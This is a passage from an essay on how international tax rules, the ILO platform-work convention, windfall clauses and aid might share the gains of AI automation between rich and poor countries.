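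Poorer countries have pressed for new tax rules at the UN, where every state has an equal vote. Governments are negotiating a framework convention and two protocols, one on income from cross-border services, according to IISD's *Inside the UN Tax Convention Negotiations*. In *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft*, Agata (2026) contrasts these talks with the OECD's closed-door bargaining.

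That protocol could let the insurer's government tax the foreign AI company. For example, a 10 per cent tax on a $400,000 fee would raise $40,000. The AI company might raise its price in response, and the insurer would then effectively pay part of the tax.

Governments are still negotiating the UN tax convention and are due to finish in 2027. They began negotiating the text line by line in August 2026, at the fifth of nine planned sessions. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* reports that they remain divided over which countries should be allowed to tax which profits. Ganter's *Global tax rules at a turning point?* describes a heated dispute over this in February. Live updates in Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* report that another two-week session has opened since.

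The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025. Other countries can adopt a convention without it, but if a country already has a tax treaty with the United States, that treaty would still govern how it taxes American companies. A country without such a treaty would have more freedom, though it might face the same kind of pressure as Canada.

### A labour treaty for online platforms

Governments have had more success agreeing on rules for platform work, in which an app or website assigns jobs to people. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty with binding standards for such work. The convention covers pay, safety, social security, management by algorithm, and companies that wrongly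 classify their employees as self-employed.

WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide* cites a World Bank estimate that between 154 and 435 million people did platform work in 2023. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* explains that the convention covers online freelancers and data workers as well as drivers and couriers. Data workers include people who label examples for training AI.

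The argument for a common standard is similar to the argument for a minimum tax. A website can send a data-labelling task to almost any country, so a country that raises its standards alone may lose the work to a cheaper one. Drivers and couriers, however, serve local customers, so national law can protect them well enough.

But the convention protects people only while they have work. It doesn't oblige a company to keep using workers once AI can do the same task, and if the convention makes them more expensive, some companies may automate sooner. It also binds only countries that ratify it, and governments must now decide whether to do so, according to Ius Laboris' *ILO adopts global standard on platform work* (2026). The United States has ratified only 14 of the ILO's more than 190 conventions.

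### Sharing the gains between countries

Minimum standards on tax and labour would make it harder for countries to undercut each other, but they wouldn't send much money to a country that had lost its main industry. Some economists therefore want the countries that gain most from AI to share their gains more directly.

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in a paper for the Brookings Institution, consider what governments should do if machines make human labour redundant. They discuss a basic income, which people could receive while still working for purpose or companionship. They think governments should encourage work only if it has benefits that people overlook when deciding whether to work, such as social ties or political stability. The United States could tax its AI companies to pay for a basic income, but Bangladesh might have nothing comparable to tax if foreign factories automated the work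 its garment industry now does.

Many poor countries have grown richer by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021) that automation could take away that advantage while most of the profits go to a few companies in rich countries. A poor country could then lose overall, and its winners would gain too little to compensate its losers. Korinek and Stiglitz want governments to encourage technology that raises demand for workers, and they call for international rules on tax, competition and intellectual property that spread the gains more widely. Governments of rich countries would have to agree to these rules, most of which would reduce their own companies' profits.

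In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies, rather than governments, would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, and 20 per cent on profits between 1 and 10 per cent of world output. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with $2 trillion in profits would owe $209 billion, about as much as rich countries gave in official aid in 2024.

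Companies should find this promise easier to make now than later, because none of them knows whether it will ever owe anything. A company that saw a 1 per cent chance of owing $209 billion would be giving up only about $2 billion on average. Keeping the promise would be much harder. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap in 2025 and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. That stake could still fund a great deal of good work, but the change shows that a company can rewrite its own commitment once large profits look likely. A contract that outsiders could enforce would be safer, though the company's home government could still tax the windfall first.

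Rich countries could also share chips or access to AI models. Access is the easiest to agree on because it costs the provider little and may win it new customers. The Global Fund for AI and China's new AI organisation both tend to favour this kind of help. A hospital in Ghana could benefit greatly from a good medical model, but free access would not replace a dismissed call-centre worker's wages.

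### Why would rich countries pay?

Rich countries have a poor record of sending money abroad when they get nothing definite in return. In 1970 the UN General Assembly set a target for them to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. In 2024 only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it.

*Ruling Ourselves* (2017), by Ben Harack and colleagues at Vision of Earth, names automation as one of six areas for work on improving global cooperation. The aim is for societies to "not only survive widespread automation, but to thrive". Another area is "holistic security", in which countries help each other succeed wherever this is a cost-effective way to make everyone safer. On this view, rich countries that pay to help others would be protecting themselves, and automation matters partly because a society under strain is a worse partner.

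Some evidence supports this last point. In 2021 Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that western Europeans in jobs more vulnerable to industrial robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, which tend to be hostile to international institutions. But the people studied lived in rich countries, whose governments could help them without a treaty. The finding therefore gives Germany a good reason to support its own workers, but a much weaker reason to pay for a basic income in Bangladesh.

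Rich countries are more likely to pay poorer ones if they get something specific in return. Richer members of the Montreal Protocol financed substitutes for poorer countries because they needed those countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals. A treaty on dangerous AI could similarly offer money or access to AI in exchange for accepting inspections. But most poor countries can't build dangerous AI at present, so rich countries have little need to buy their cooperation. The countries with the most to offer would be those with data centres and chip factories, which are probably not the ones that automation would hurt most.
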